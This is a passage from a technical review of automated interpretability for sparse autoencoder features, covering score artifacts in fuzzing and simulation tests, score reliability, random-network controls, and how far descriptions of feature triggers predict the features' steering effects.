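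The two errors also require different searches. Researchers can find firings outside the description by running the network on a large amount of text, drawing firings at random from every activation level, and checking each one against the description. This takes fairly little work because running the network shows where the feature fires. If 300 independent firings from one level all fit, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the firings at that level fall outside the description. To find texts that fit the description but don't activate the feature, researchers first need texts that fit. For rare concepts, they usually have to write these texts or generate them with a language model.

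The 1% limit applies only to the kinds of text in the sample. For neuron 221, even a thousand examples from Quora would have given no hint of the pockets and briefcases.

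## What a high score can come from besides a correct description

The criterion assumes that a good score comes from the description. If a scorer could do just as well without the description, its score would not be evidence of what the feature means. Researchers have looked for clues in the test items that reveal the answer, scored the same features repeatedly under different conditions, and scored features from networks with random weights.

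### Counting the marks

Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features with their descriptions and scores, stores the results of many fuzzing runs. Chen examined 1,001 of these runs, covering 500 randomly chosen features of an SAE on GPT-2 Small. A typical run has 20 texts that activate the feature and five that don't, and every text has some tokens marked.

The program that builds the runs marks tokens differently in texts that activate the feature and texts that don't. In an activating text, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest activation in that text. In each non-activating text, it marks random tokens, as many as the average number of active tokens per activating text, rounded up. That average counts all active tokens, including those below the 30% threshold.

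Suppose a feature is active on an average of 3.2 tokens per text, but only one or two of those tokens reach the 30% level. The activating texts then have one or two marks each, while the others all have four. Anyone who notices this can sort the texts by counting marks, without reading the texts or the description. In the real runs, activating texts averaged 1.9 marks and the others 3.6.

Chen tested a rule that answers "yes" unless a text has exactly the number of marks that the program gives to non-activating texts. Its balanced accuracy was 0.969, while the language models that had read the descriptions averaged 0.838. Using this rule requires knowing that number of marks in advance. A version that doesn't require it answers "yes" whenever a text has fewer marks than the most heavily marked text in the run. This version scored 0.905, and 0.902 on another 500 features, where the language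 models averaged 0.844. The comparison was inconclusive on a Gemma model with only 27 stored runs.

Scorers can also use the position of the marks and the order of the texts as clues. Neuronpedia cuts its GPT-2 texts to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so 91% of activating texts peak on the middle token. A random sampler marks the non-activating texts, but it restarts from the same seed each time and almost never marks the middle token. OpenAI's published test sets for GPT-2 XL list the five most active excerpts first. The table compares rules that use only these clues with language models that had the descriptions. Jev, one of the scorers, is a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text.

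| Test | Clue | Rule that uses only the clue | Language model with the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, Neuronpedia | Number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Fuzzing, Neuronpedia | Whether the middle token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Simulation, Neuronpedia's texts | Position of the middle token | 0.720 | 0.478 (Jev) |
| Simulation, OpenAI's excerpts | Place in the file | 0.227 | 0.160 (GPT-4) |

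GPT-4 didn't see what order the excerpts were in, so it can't have used the order as a clue. In detection, the texts are shown without marks, so counting marks can't help.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them. The reconstruction is probably right, because the scoring software that Neuronpedia now specifies produces the same marks and also reproduces the stored order of the texts in every run.

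### Did the scorers use the clues?

A simple rule can score higher than a language model even if the model didn't use that rule. To test whether Llama 3.1 70B used the counting rule, Chen gave each non-activating text the marks of an activating one and had Llama score everything again. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, no better than guessing, while Llama's changed by only 0.001 from its original 0.861.

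Llama rejected about 97% of the non-activating texts in both versions, so it must have accepted about 75% of the activating ones. Most of its mistakes were therefore rejections of activating texts. A description that leaves out a second meaning would cause such mistakes, but so would a weak scorer or an overly narrow phrase.

The evidence on Gemini 2.0 Flash is less clear. Within the same run, it accepted activating texts 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark. That could mean it used the position of the marks, or that these texts were harder to judge. But Llama's acceptance rate on the same texts fell by only about 4 points, which could be chance. Google has since withdrawn Gemini 2.0 Flash, so Chen couldn't test it with the new marks. A substitute, Gemma 3 27B, scored 0.028 higher without the clues, whereas we would expect a lower score if it had relied on them.

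Chen also built a simulation test without the position clue. For each of 49 features, the test used about ten 64-token passages of ordinary web text, half of which activated the feature at a random position. Jev's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it was given the right description, and 0.013 when it was given a different feature's description. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019.

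Both models used the descriptions. But a correlation of 0.331 leaves about 89% of the variance unexplained, so the typical description in this test was much too inaccurate to meet the criterion.

The clues don't seem to have changed which features score best. Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's short texts and on the natural passages had a rank correlation of 0.732. Its average score was higher on the short texts, at 0.478, but a follow-up experiment indicated that the gap came from their length, not the centered peak. Replacing the marks also barely changed the difference between Llama's scores for a large and a small SAE on Gemma 2 9B.

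Published rankings could still be wrong, because Chen's main test for a changed ranking may not be sensitive enough to detect one. When Chen planted a position clue, scores rose but the features stayed in nearly the same order, so the experiment couldn't show whether the test would detect a real reordering.

### A minimum standard for scores

Chen proposes that researchers report every score beside the best score that a rule can get on the same items without the description. Let *E* be the description, *E*′ a shuffled one, and 𝒢 a set of such rules chosen in advance. The score is evidence about *E* only if

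$$S(E) > \max_{g\in\mathcal{G}} S(g) \quad\text{and}\quad S(E') \le \max_{g\in\mathcal{G}} S(g)$$

The stored fuzzing scores fail this standard because 0.838 is lower than 0.969. Jev's result on natural text passes because the right description scored 0.331, while a shuffled one scored 0.013 and the best rule that always guesses the same position scored 0.015. A description whose score fails may still be correct, but that score can't be used to support it.

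Chen also recommends separating two skills that the simulation score combines. A scorer gets credit for recognizing which excerpts are active overall, and also for finding the active tokens within them. The score can be written as

$$r = r_b\,\eta\,\hat\eta + r_w\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)}$$

Here *r*_b is the correlation between the excerpts' real and predicted average activations, and *r*_w is the correlation between the tokens' real and predicted deviations from those averages. The share of the variance in real activations that lies between excerpts is η², and η̂² is the same share for the predicted activations.

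On 400 of OpenAI's neurons, a predictor given only the average activation of each excerpt would score 0.288 on average (the mean η), well above GPT-4's 0.160. Jev scored 0.331 on natural text, of which 0.285 came from differences within passages and only 0.045 from differences between them.

This separation helps in judging whether a feature has a single meaning. Suppose a feature fires on "whisk" and "oven". The description "cooking" would identify the right excerpts and get credit under the first term of the formula, even if the scorer could not predict which words in a recipe activate the feature.

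Chen's standard is a low bar for the criterion because it only requires the description to contain some information. By the earlier calculation, a description that names only one of two equally common meanings can score 0.75 on detection. If the test has no clues, a shuffled description and the best rule that uses no description would both score about 0.5, so the incomplete description would pass easily.

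### Scoring the same feature twice

A feature's meaning doesn't change between tests, so its score shouldn't change much either. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measures how much scores change, using SAEs on two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. The researchers used the same model to score up to 267 features per condition, and separately varied the text collection, the random draw of activating examples, the model that wrote the description, and the description's wording.

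They summarize the results with the intraclass correlation coefficient, a measure of reliability:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The coefficient is the variance between different features' scores, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of a single feature's score across runs. If the standard deviation is 0.1 between features and 0.2 between repeated scores of one feature, the coefficient is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04), or 0.2. The researchers call values of at least 0.75 good and values below 0.5 poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when features' scores differ no more than they would by chance.

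Each cell gives the value for Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second.

| What changed between runs | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

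Rewording a description had little effect on simulation and detection scores, but drawing new examples, even from the same collection, changed every score substantially. A feature's simulation score on one draw did not predict its score on the next. This fits the audit of GPT-2 neurons, in which a few excerpts could easily leave out the cases that would expose a bad description.

Detection on Pythia had a coefficient of 0.18 between draws. If scores follow a normal distribution, about 56% of the features in the top half on one draw would be in the top half on another, compared with 50% by chance. Averaging several draws helps. With *k* independent draws, the reliability of the average is

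$$\mathrm{ICC}_k = \frac{k\,\mathrm{ICC}}{1+(k-1)\,\mathrm{ICC}}$$

By this formula, detection would need about 14 draws to reach 0.75.

The highest-scoring features also changed between draws. For simulation and detection, the top ten on one draw and the top ten on another shared about as many features as two random sets of ten from 250 would (0.4 on average), or fewer. Someone who publishes the ten "most monosemantic" features from a single run is therefore likely to get a mostly different list from the next run.

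In simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% of the total variance in scores, while the type of SAE accounted for less than 7%. The four procedural choices together accounted for more variance than the type of SAE for every score on both models. This makes results harder to compare between papers that make different choices. Averages over many features were much steadier. For example, Pythia's average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections.

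Some of the differences between collections may be real, because a feature that responds to program code can reasonably score differently on Wikipedia and on GitHub. But the researchers found equally poor agreement between the Pile and C4. Both are collections of general text, so specialization is a less likely explanation.

The coefficient can also be low because the features are all described about equally well, so that their order means little. The study used one layer of each model, so other layers might give different results. Even so, one draw of examples is not enough to classify an individual feature as monosemantic.

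Repeating a test can't reveal every problem with it. Chen points out that a clue present in every run adds no variation between runs, so a score that depends on it could look perfectly reliable.

### Features of networks that learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used random networks as a different kind of control. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. The earlier test with shuffled weights used a model with only one layer.

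A language model starts by converting each token into a fixed list of numbers, its embedding. The researchers compared five versions of each model:

- **Trained:** the ordinary model.
- **Random weights and embeddings:** random numbers replace everything the model learned, with the same mean and variance as in each original set of weights.
- **Random weights only:** the model keeps its learned embeddings, along with the weights that turn its final activations into predictions.
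- **Untrained:** the model as it was before its first training step.
- **Noise control:** the trained model, but with a new random embedding every time a token occurs, so that the same word never looks the same twice.

Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each SAE and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. The score is the chance that the scorer rates a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, the trained and random versions had similar scores at every layer tested, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The gap between the trained and random versions was larger in the smallest models.

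The scorer's failure on the noise control also suggests that it relied mostly on the descriptions rather than on clues from the marks. If much of its score had come from the marks, it should have done well on the control too. Chen's finding for a version of the same model agrees with this conclusion.

A random network can produce features with good descriptions because it treats every occurrence of a word in a similar way. Suppose the input is a sum of a few word directions, **x** = **Dz**, where the columns of **D** are the directions and **z** records which ones are present. Multiplying by any fixed matrix **W** gives

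$$\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x} = (\mathbf{W}\mathbf{D})\,\mathbf{z}$$

Changing the directions leaves **z** the same, so an SAE can still find a direction for "vegetables" even though the network has learned nothing about vegetables. Heap and colleagues found that small random networks with nonlinear steps can make such structure easier for an SAE to find. They leave open whether this effect or simple preservation of the structure explains the results in full-sized models.

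The features themselves differed. Heap and colleagues measured token entropy, which is how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens in its strongest examples. It is 0 if all the activation falls on one token. The examples below come from Pythia-6.9B.

| Version | Shortened description | Token entropy | Fuzzing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights only | The "&" symbol | 0.00 | 1.000 |
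| Random weights and embeddings | The word "vegetables" | 0.00 | 0.960 |
| Random weights and embeddings | Technical terms for media, often with "audio" and "laid" | 0.07 | 0.978 |
| Trained | The color "black" | 0.10 | 0.993 |
| Trained | Numbers used as identifiers | 0.41 | 0.957 |
| Trained | First parts of surnames | 0.64 | 0.900 |
| Noise control | Nouns or function words, often near punctuation | 0.55 | 0.485 |

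In the random versions of the models, features generally scored worse as their activation spread over more tokens. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. This difference doesn't show up in averages over all features. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score doesn't show that an SAE has found something the network learned to compute. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

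The "vegetables" feature seems to respond to exactly one word, so it is monosemantic in the sense used here, and this result is not direct evidence against the criterion. The feature's score doesn't show that the network had learned a concept of vegetables, but the criterion doesn't imply that it had. A defender of the criterion can accept that random networks have monosemantic features and that many of them are trivial.

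The feature described with "audio" and "laid" is a harder case for the criterion because it appears to respond to two unrelated words. Its printed examples include texts about speakers and one about "laid back" sweatshirts. The explainer's description included both words and scored 0.978. A feature in the trained model is similar. Its description covers fragments of words such as "install" and "intimidate" and scores 0.970, although its five printed examples show only fragments of words like "intimidate".

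Another feature of a random network has the description "Polite expressions of gratitude", which scored 0.946. In all five printed examples, the feature fires on the letters "cou", in words such as "couple" and the French "découvrir". The feature may also fire on words of thanks in examples that aren't shown, or the description may be wrong. Either way, the description got a very high score even though it misses the feature's strongest firings.

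### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomized parts of the SAE instead. Their main tests used Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 73,728 features. An SAE's encoder, the weights *W*ₑ in the earlier formula, determines when each feature fires. Its decoder consists of the directions **d**ᵢ that rebuild the layer's activations. The researchers compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

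- **Frozen decoder:** the directions **d**ᵢ stay at their random starting values.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights *W*ₑ stay random, and training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

GPT-4o-mini wrote a description for each of 200 features, based on up to 15 texts that strongly activate the feature. It then used the description to judge whether the feature would activate on 50 new texts that do activate it and 50 random ones that don't. The average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one with a soft-frozen decoder. Korznikov and colleagues call the features of the restricted SAEs monosemantic based on such scores and a brief inspection of examples. They conclude that the usual tests can't show whether an SAE has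 found meaningful features, but stress that they are criticizing the tests, not SAEs in general.

The soft-frozen result is less surprising than it may seem. The encoder was free to learn, and a description's score depends only on when the feature fires. The directions were also less random than the name suggests. If **r** is the random starting direction and **u** is any direction at right angles to it, the rule allows

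$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

This direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with **u**. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about ±0.02. Training could therefore still bring each direction much closer to a meaningful one than chance would.

The frozen encoder is the more relevant control for the criterion, because training can't change which direction in the network's activations makes a feature fire. About 30% of its features scored above 0.7. This fits the earlier finding that in BERT, the sentences that most strongly activate a random direction often share a clear pattern. But 0.7 is a low threshold, because on a test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, a perfect scorer would reach it with a description that covers only 40% of the feature's firings.

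## Whether descriptions that predict activations also predict effects

A description's score depends only on when the feature fires, so a good score can't guarantee a particular effect. But training shapes all the layers together, so a feature that responds to legal terms may usually affect what the model writes about law. If such links were reliable, we could infer effects from descriptions and skip most causal tests. Huang and colleagues found no such link for single GPT-2 neurons. SAE features are a fairer test because each is supposed to have one meaning.

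### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues scored SAE features of Gemma 2 9B by their effects as well as by when they fire. Their intervention score works as follows:

1. Collect 40 passages in which the feature fires, and cut each one off at the first token that activates it.
2. In ten of the passages, raise the feature's activation and list the tokens whose probability rises most. The explainer reads these lists and writes a short description of what the feature promotes, such as "numbers".
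3. Have the model continue the other 30 passages by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature's activation raised.
4. Have a scorer read each continuation and estimate how probable the description is as a label for it.

For a description *E*, the score is the average difference

$$S = \overline{\log p(E \mid \text{steered text})} - \overline{\log p(E \mid \text{ordinary text})}$$

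If the scorer gives "numbers" a probability of 1 in 1,000 after ordinary text and 1 in 100 after steered text, the difference in log probability is ln 10, or about 2.3. Strong enough steering can make almost any feature easy to describe, because the model then writes the same few words every time. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjusted the steering strength each time so that it changed the model's next-token probabilities by a fixed amount.

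Features of the trained SAE scored clearly higher than features of an SAE with random weights, and they scored higher with their own descriptions than with descriptions shuffled between features. Scores also rose in later layers, which are closer to the output, but random features stayed hard to describe even there.

Intervention scores were weakly related to fuzzing scores. At layer 32, features with higher fuzzing scores had slightly lower intervention scores on average. In early layers, almost all intervention scores were low, so there was little correlation. There was also little correlation at layer 41, the last layer, and Paulo and colleagues could not explain why.

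Fuzzing tests a description written from the texts that activate the feature, while the intervention score tests a different description, written from the feature's effects. The result therefore means that features with easily described triggers aren't generally the ones with easily described effects. It doesn't show how often a description of the trigger gives the wrong idea of the effect.

To learn whether a description that predicts a feature's activations also predicts its effects, researchers have to test the same description against both. *FADE* (2025), a set of four tests for descriptions, includes one for effects. In Boggust and colleagues' implementation, a judge rates how well texts generated while steering the feature match the description. The score compares the share of matches at the most successful steering strength with the share when the feature is switched off. *FADE* concludes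 that methods that rely on a single measure, such as simulation, often produce incomplete or misleading descriptions.

### Descriptions of triggers and of effects

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for thousands of features in four language models. They used ordinary descriptions, written from texts that strongly activate a feature, and descriptions from two methods that start from the feature's effects.

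**Vocabulary projection** needs no text. It multiplies the feature's direction **d** by *W*ᵤ, the weights that turn the model's final activations into a score for each token:

$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{d})$$

LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies just before this step. The explainer receives the 50 tokens with the highest scores in **w** and the 50 with the lowest.

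**Token change** runs the model on 32 short random texts, holds the feature at a high value, and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores changed most. Unlike vocabulary projection, it includes how the layers between the feature and the output change the feature's contribution.

Each description was then tested in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more strongly on average. This test is easy to pass, since it can be enough for one of the five to activate the feature. For the output test, a judge saw three sets of texts, one steered with the feature and two with other features chosen at random, and had to pick the set that matched the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

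For features in the main stream of activations of Gemma 2 2B, the judge picked the right set for 49% of the ordinary descriptions, 57% of those from vocabulary projection and 55% of those from token change. If the judge recognized the right set for a share *k* of features and guessed for the rest, then

$$k + \frac{1-k}{3} = 0.49$$

so *k* is about 0.24, compared with 0.35 for vocabulary projection. So descriptions of triggers do carry some information about effects, but for most features they aren't enough to recognize the steered text. Descriptions written from effects do better without being reliable either. Some of the failures may come from the test, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call fairly noisy.

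On the input test, ordinary descriptions usually scored higher. For Gemma 2, combining both kinds of evidence improved on the best single method by 6% to 10% on both tests. Part of this gain may come from length. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer description gives the sentence writer more chances to include a word that activates the feature. A description that lists several unrelated triggers would benefit in the same way.

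A feature's effects can also help show what activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that a public database listed as never firing, and built prompts from the tokens each feature promotes or suppresses and from descriptions based on those tokens. The prompts activated 62% of the features in the residual stream and 9% of those in MLP layers. In about three quarters of the successful cases, a single promoted or suppressed token after the start-of-text marker was enough. They tried 1,600 prompts per feature, so some of these activations may have been accidental.

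### Do better-described features steer better?

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* reports that the two kinds of feature tend to occur in different layers of Gemma 2. In the first half of the layers, the tokens that a feature's direction promotes often match the tokens that activate it, but raising the feature does little to make the model produce them. In the last third, the two sets of tokens match less often, but raising the feature is more likely to make the model produce the promoted tokens. Features in between tend to score low on both measures.

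As with the reputation feature, the match with the triggers can be low even when the triggers are easy to describe. A feature that promotes the word "hair" should fire just before that word, on tokens such as "her", so it would score 0 on this measure even if a short phrase predicted every firing.

One of the paper's examples also makes it less clear what counts as predicting an effect. A feature in layer 8 fires on the word "primary". Moderate steering with it did nothing recognizable, and strong steering made the model write "school" repeatedly. The description predicts this effect well if we expect the model to continue as though "primary" had just occurred, but a judge looking for text about the word "primary" would probably call it a failure. The first expectation is probably more sensible for features in early layers.

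*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compares 90 whole SAEs, trained on three language models with five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, the researchers scored descriptions of 1,000 features by detection and steered with 100 of those features. A judge gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings.

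The researchers measured agreement between the two rankings of SAEs with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 0.30, which means that, ignoring ties, the SAE with better descriptions also steered better in about 65% of pairs. Agreement was strongest, at 0.54, among SAEs with about 50 active features per token. Among SAEs with 520 or 820, it was slightly negative but not distinguishable from zero.

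The researchers then raised each feature's activation, measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changed, and kept the features that caused large changes in either direction. The average steering score more than doubled, from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen 2.5 3B and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma 2 9B. After this selection, τ fell to −0.07, and the researchers concluded that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens among the features that steer best.

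This conclusion goes too far, because the second τ measures how description scores relate to the percentage improvement from selection, not to the steering score. Suppose selection raises one SAE from 0.10 to 0.30 and a better-described one from 0.20 to 0.40. The better-described SAE steers better both before and after selection, but this pair lowers the second τ because its improvement is 100% and the other SAE's is 200%. The second result shows that description scores don't predict how much an SAE gains from selection. The first result still supports a weak link between descriptions and steering for whole SAEs.

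None of this bears directly on whether a feature has one meaning, since a monosemantic feature may have no effect at all.

### Which scores carry over to interventions

Researchers often choose features for steering by how closely their activations are associated with some behavior. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found across several tasks that the features ranked highest by such statistics weren't the best set for steering. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) explains why this can happen.

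Their simplest example works like the tiny network of Makelov and colleagues, in which one activation always matches the output but has no influence on it. A line fitted to that activation predicts the output perfectly, with a slope of 1, and no amount of natural text would show that changing the activation has no effect. The same problem affects any statistic that uses only recorded activations and outputs, including correlations, rank tests, differences between averages and the weights of a linear classifier.

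With access to the network's weights, researchers can instead compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each activation changes. For an intervention that adds Δ to the activations **x**, the predicted effect is

$$\alpha = \text{average over prompts of } \Delta(\mathbf{x})\cdot\nabla F(\mathbf{x})$$

where *F* is the output of interest, such as the log probability of the right answer. This takes one backward pass through the network per prompt.

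Guo and colleagues tested both approaches on SAEs for four language models, with tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. When they switched off single features, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91% to 97% of the cases where anything changed. A linear fit was right in 17% to 35%. The linear fit scored below 50% partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. It used only the last token of each prompt, where many of the features never fired.

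For small amounts of steering, the gradient closely matched the real effect, but the slope of the linear fit was typically more than a hundred times too large. The gradient became unreliable for strong steering, and at five times a feature's highest observed activation, the gradient's predictions were off by more than half for most features.

The choice of score also affected which features looked important. Given "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Switching off the feature that one statistical method ranked first barely changed that probability, while switching off the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues selected this example after seeing their results, but for every model and task, sets of features chosen by gradient had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or linear fits. In three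 of the four models, they also had larger effects on average than sets chosen by the method in the Turkish example.

This study tested scores that use the model's output, not verbal descriptions. Description scores are computed without the output, so they seem even less likely to predict effects on their own. Researchers may still be able to predict some effects without intervening. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) used properties such as a feature's direction, how often it fires and which features it fires with to screen for features that can be steered with few side effects. Screening reduced side effects on new texts, although the kind it reduced differed between models.

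### Replacing activations with predicted ones

A more demanding test is to run the network on activations predicted from descriptions. Bills and colleagues did this in 2023, replacing the activations of one GPT-2 neuron at a time. A single neuron contributes little to the output, so they couldn't show whether the errors of many descriptions add up.

In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) replaced a whole layer of the small model Pythia 160M. They trained a transcoder on that layer, which is a relative of the SAE that predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. The transcoder has 32,768 features, of which 32 are active on each token. Llama 3 8B used each feature's description to predict the feature's activation on the last token of each of 10,000 passages, making about 327 million predictions in total.

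Llama predicted far too many high activations, so the researchers adjusted each feature's predictions to have the same distribution as its real activations:

$$\hat a_{\text{new}} = F_{\text{real}}^{-1}\big(F_{\text{predicted}}(\hat a)\big)$$

Here *F* is the share of values at or below a given value. A prediction higher than 99.9% of the feature's other predictions becomes an activation higher than 99.9% of its real activations. The researchers then kept the 32 highest activations on each token and fed the result into the rest of the model.

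With its real activations, the transcoder alone reduced the model to about the level of an earlier version trained on 25% of the data. With all the activations predicted from descriptions, the model was about as good as a version trained on 10% to 15%. Setting the layer's output to zero did about as much damage as using the predicted activations. A replacement SAE on the model's main stream of activations gave similar results. Without the adjustment, the model performed as if it had barely been trained.

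Paulo and Belrose mostly blame false positives. Llama correctly identified inactive features about 80% of the time. Each token has 32,736 inactive features and 32 active ones, so a 20% error rate produces about 6,500 false positives. Even if Llama also caught every active feature, for a balanced accuracy of 0.90, fewer than 1 in 200 of its positive predictions would be correct. To produce no more false positives than there are active features, it would need to classify about 99.9% of inactive features correctly. The adjustment removes many false positives but also many correct predictions.

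Descriptions with higher detection scores led to fewer errors of both kinds, and replacing the best-described features first did less damage than replacing random ones. So the scores rank descriptions sensibly, even though almost none is precise enough for this purpose. The rewritten model and the model with the layer's output set to zero also performed similarly enough that details could change which did better. When Paulo and Belrose matched the predictions to the real activations on the test passages themselves, the rewritten model did better. A stronger predictor than Llama 3 8B might have the same effect.

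This test measures how complete the descriptions are. It provides little evidence about how many meanings a feature has, because a feature for one concept fails if its description is slightly too broad, and a feature for two concepts passes if its description covers both accurately. But if "accurately predicts" in the criterion means accurately enough to replace the feature inside the network, hardly any current description qualifies, and we can't use the criterion to determine whether those features are monosemantic.

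### One trigger and a different effect

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared by hand descriptions of what triggers 100 features of Gemma 2 2B with descriptions of those features' effects, using only descriptions that had passed the relevant test. The trigger and effect were similar in 41% of cases. In 23%, the effect was a more general version of the trigger, and in another 23% the two descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together. In the remaining 13%, they had no clear relation. For example, one feature responded to mentions of notable places, organizations or events but promoted tokens related to self-reflection and purpose.

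One feature that they describe fires in sentences about business and competition, and promotes the concept of war. Its trigger and its effect each have a good short description, but nobody would guess one description from the other. The feature still follows one rule, which is to make "war" more likely when the text is about rivalry, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

If a feature's trigger and effect counted as separate meanings, nearly every feature that helps a language model with prediction would have two, because features act on the next token, which usually differs from the current one. But nobody would call a smoke alarm ambiguous because it responds to smoke and makes a noise. The war feature likewise counts as monosemantic if it responds only to rivalry, though someone who wants to steer with it still needs a description of its effect.

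The 13% of features with no clear relation are harder to interpret. Some may follow a rule that nobody has recognized. Others may have bad descriptions, since the input test is easy to pass and a guess passes the output test a third of the time.

We could also count a feature's meanings by its effects, but a feature can have more than one effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026, *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*) studied features that fire when a model explains that it is only an AI. Pushing Gemma 2 2B moderately away from one such feature's direction replaced these disclaimers with fluent text in which the model spoke as "we". In Qwen3 1.7B, a strong push toward a similar feature produced the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of the samples were fully coherent. They checked 50 Qwen features and found no other coherent switch of this kind, because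 the text had usually broken down by the strength at which one might appear.

A feature's effects can also differ between contexts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) proposes measuring how comparable a feature's effects are across contexts, to separate features with a reusable effect from those with scattered effects. A count of effects would therefore have to specify the contexts and steering strengths, much as a count of triggers has to specify the texts. The two counts can disagree when a feature always fires on one concept but pushes the output in unrelated directions in different contexts. Such a feature has one meaning by its triggers and several by its effects, and a test of its activations would not reveal that its effects vary.
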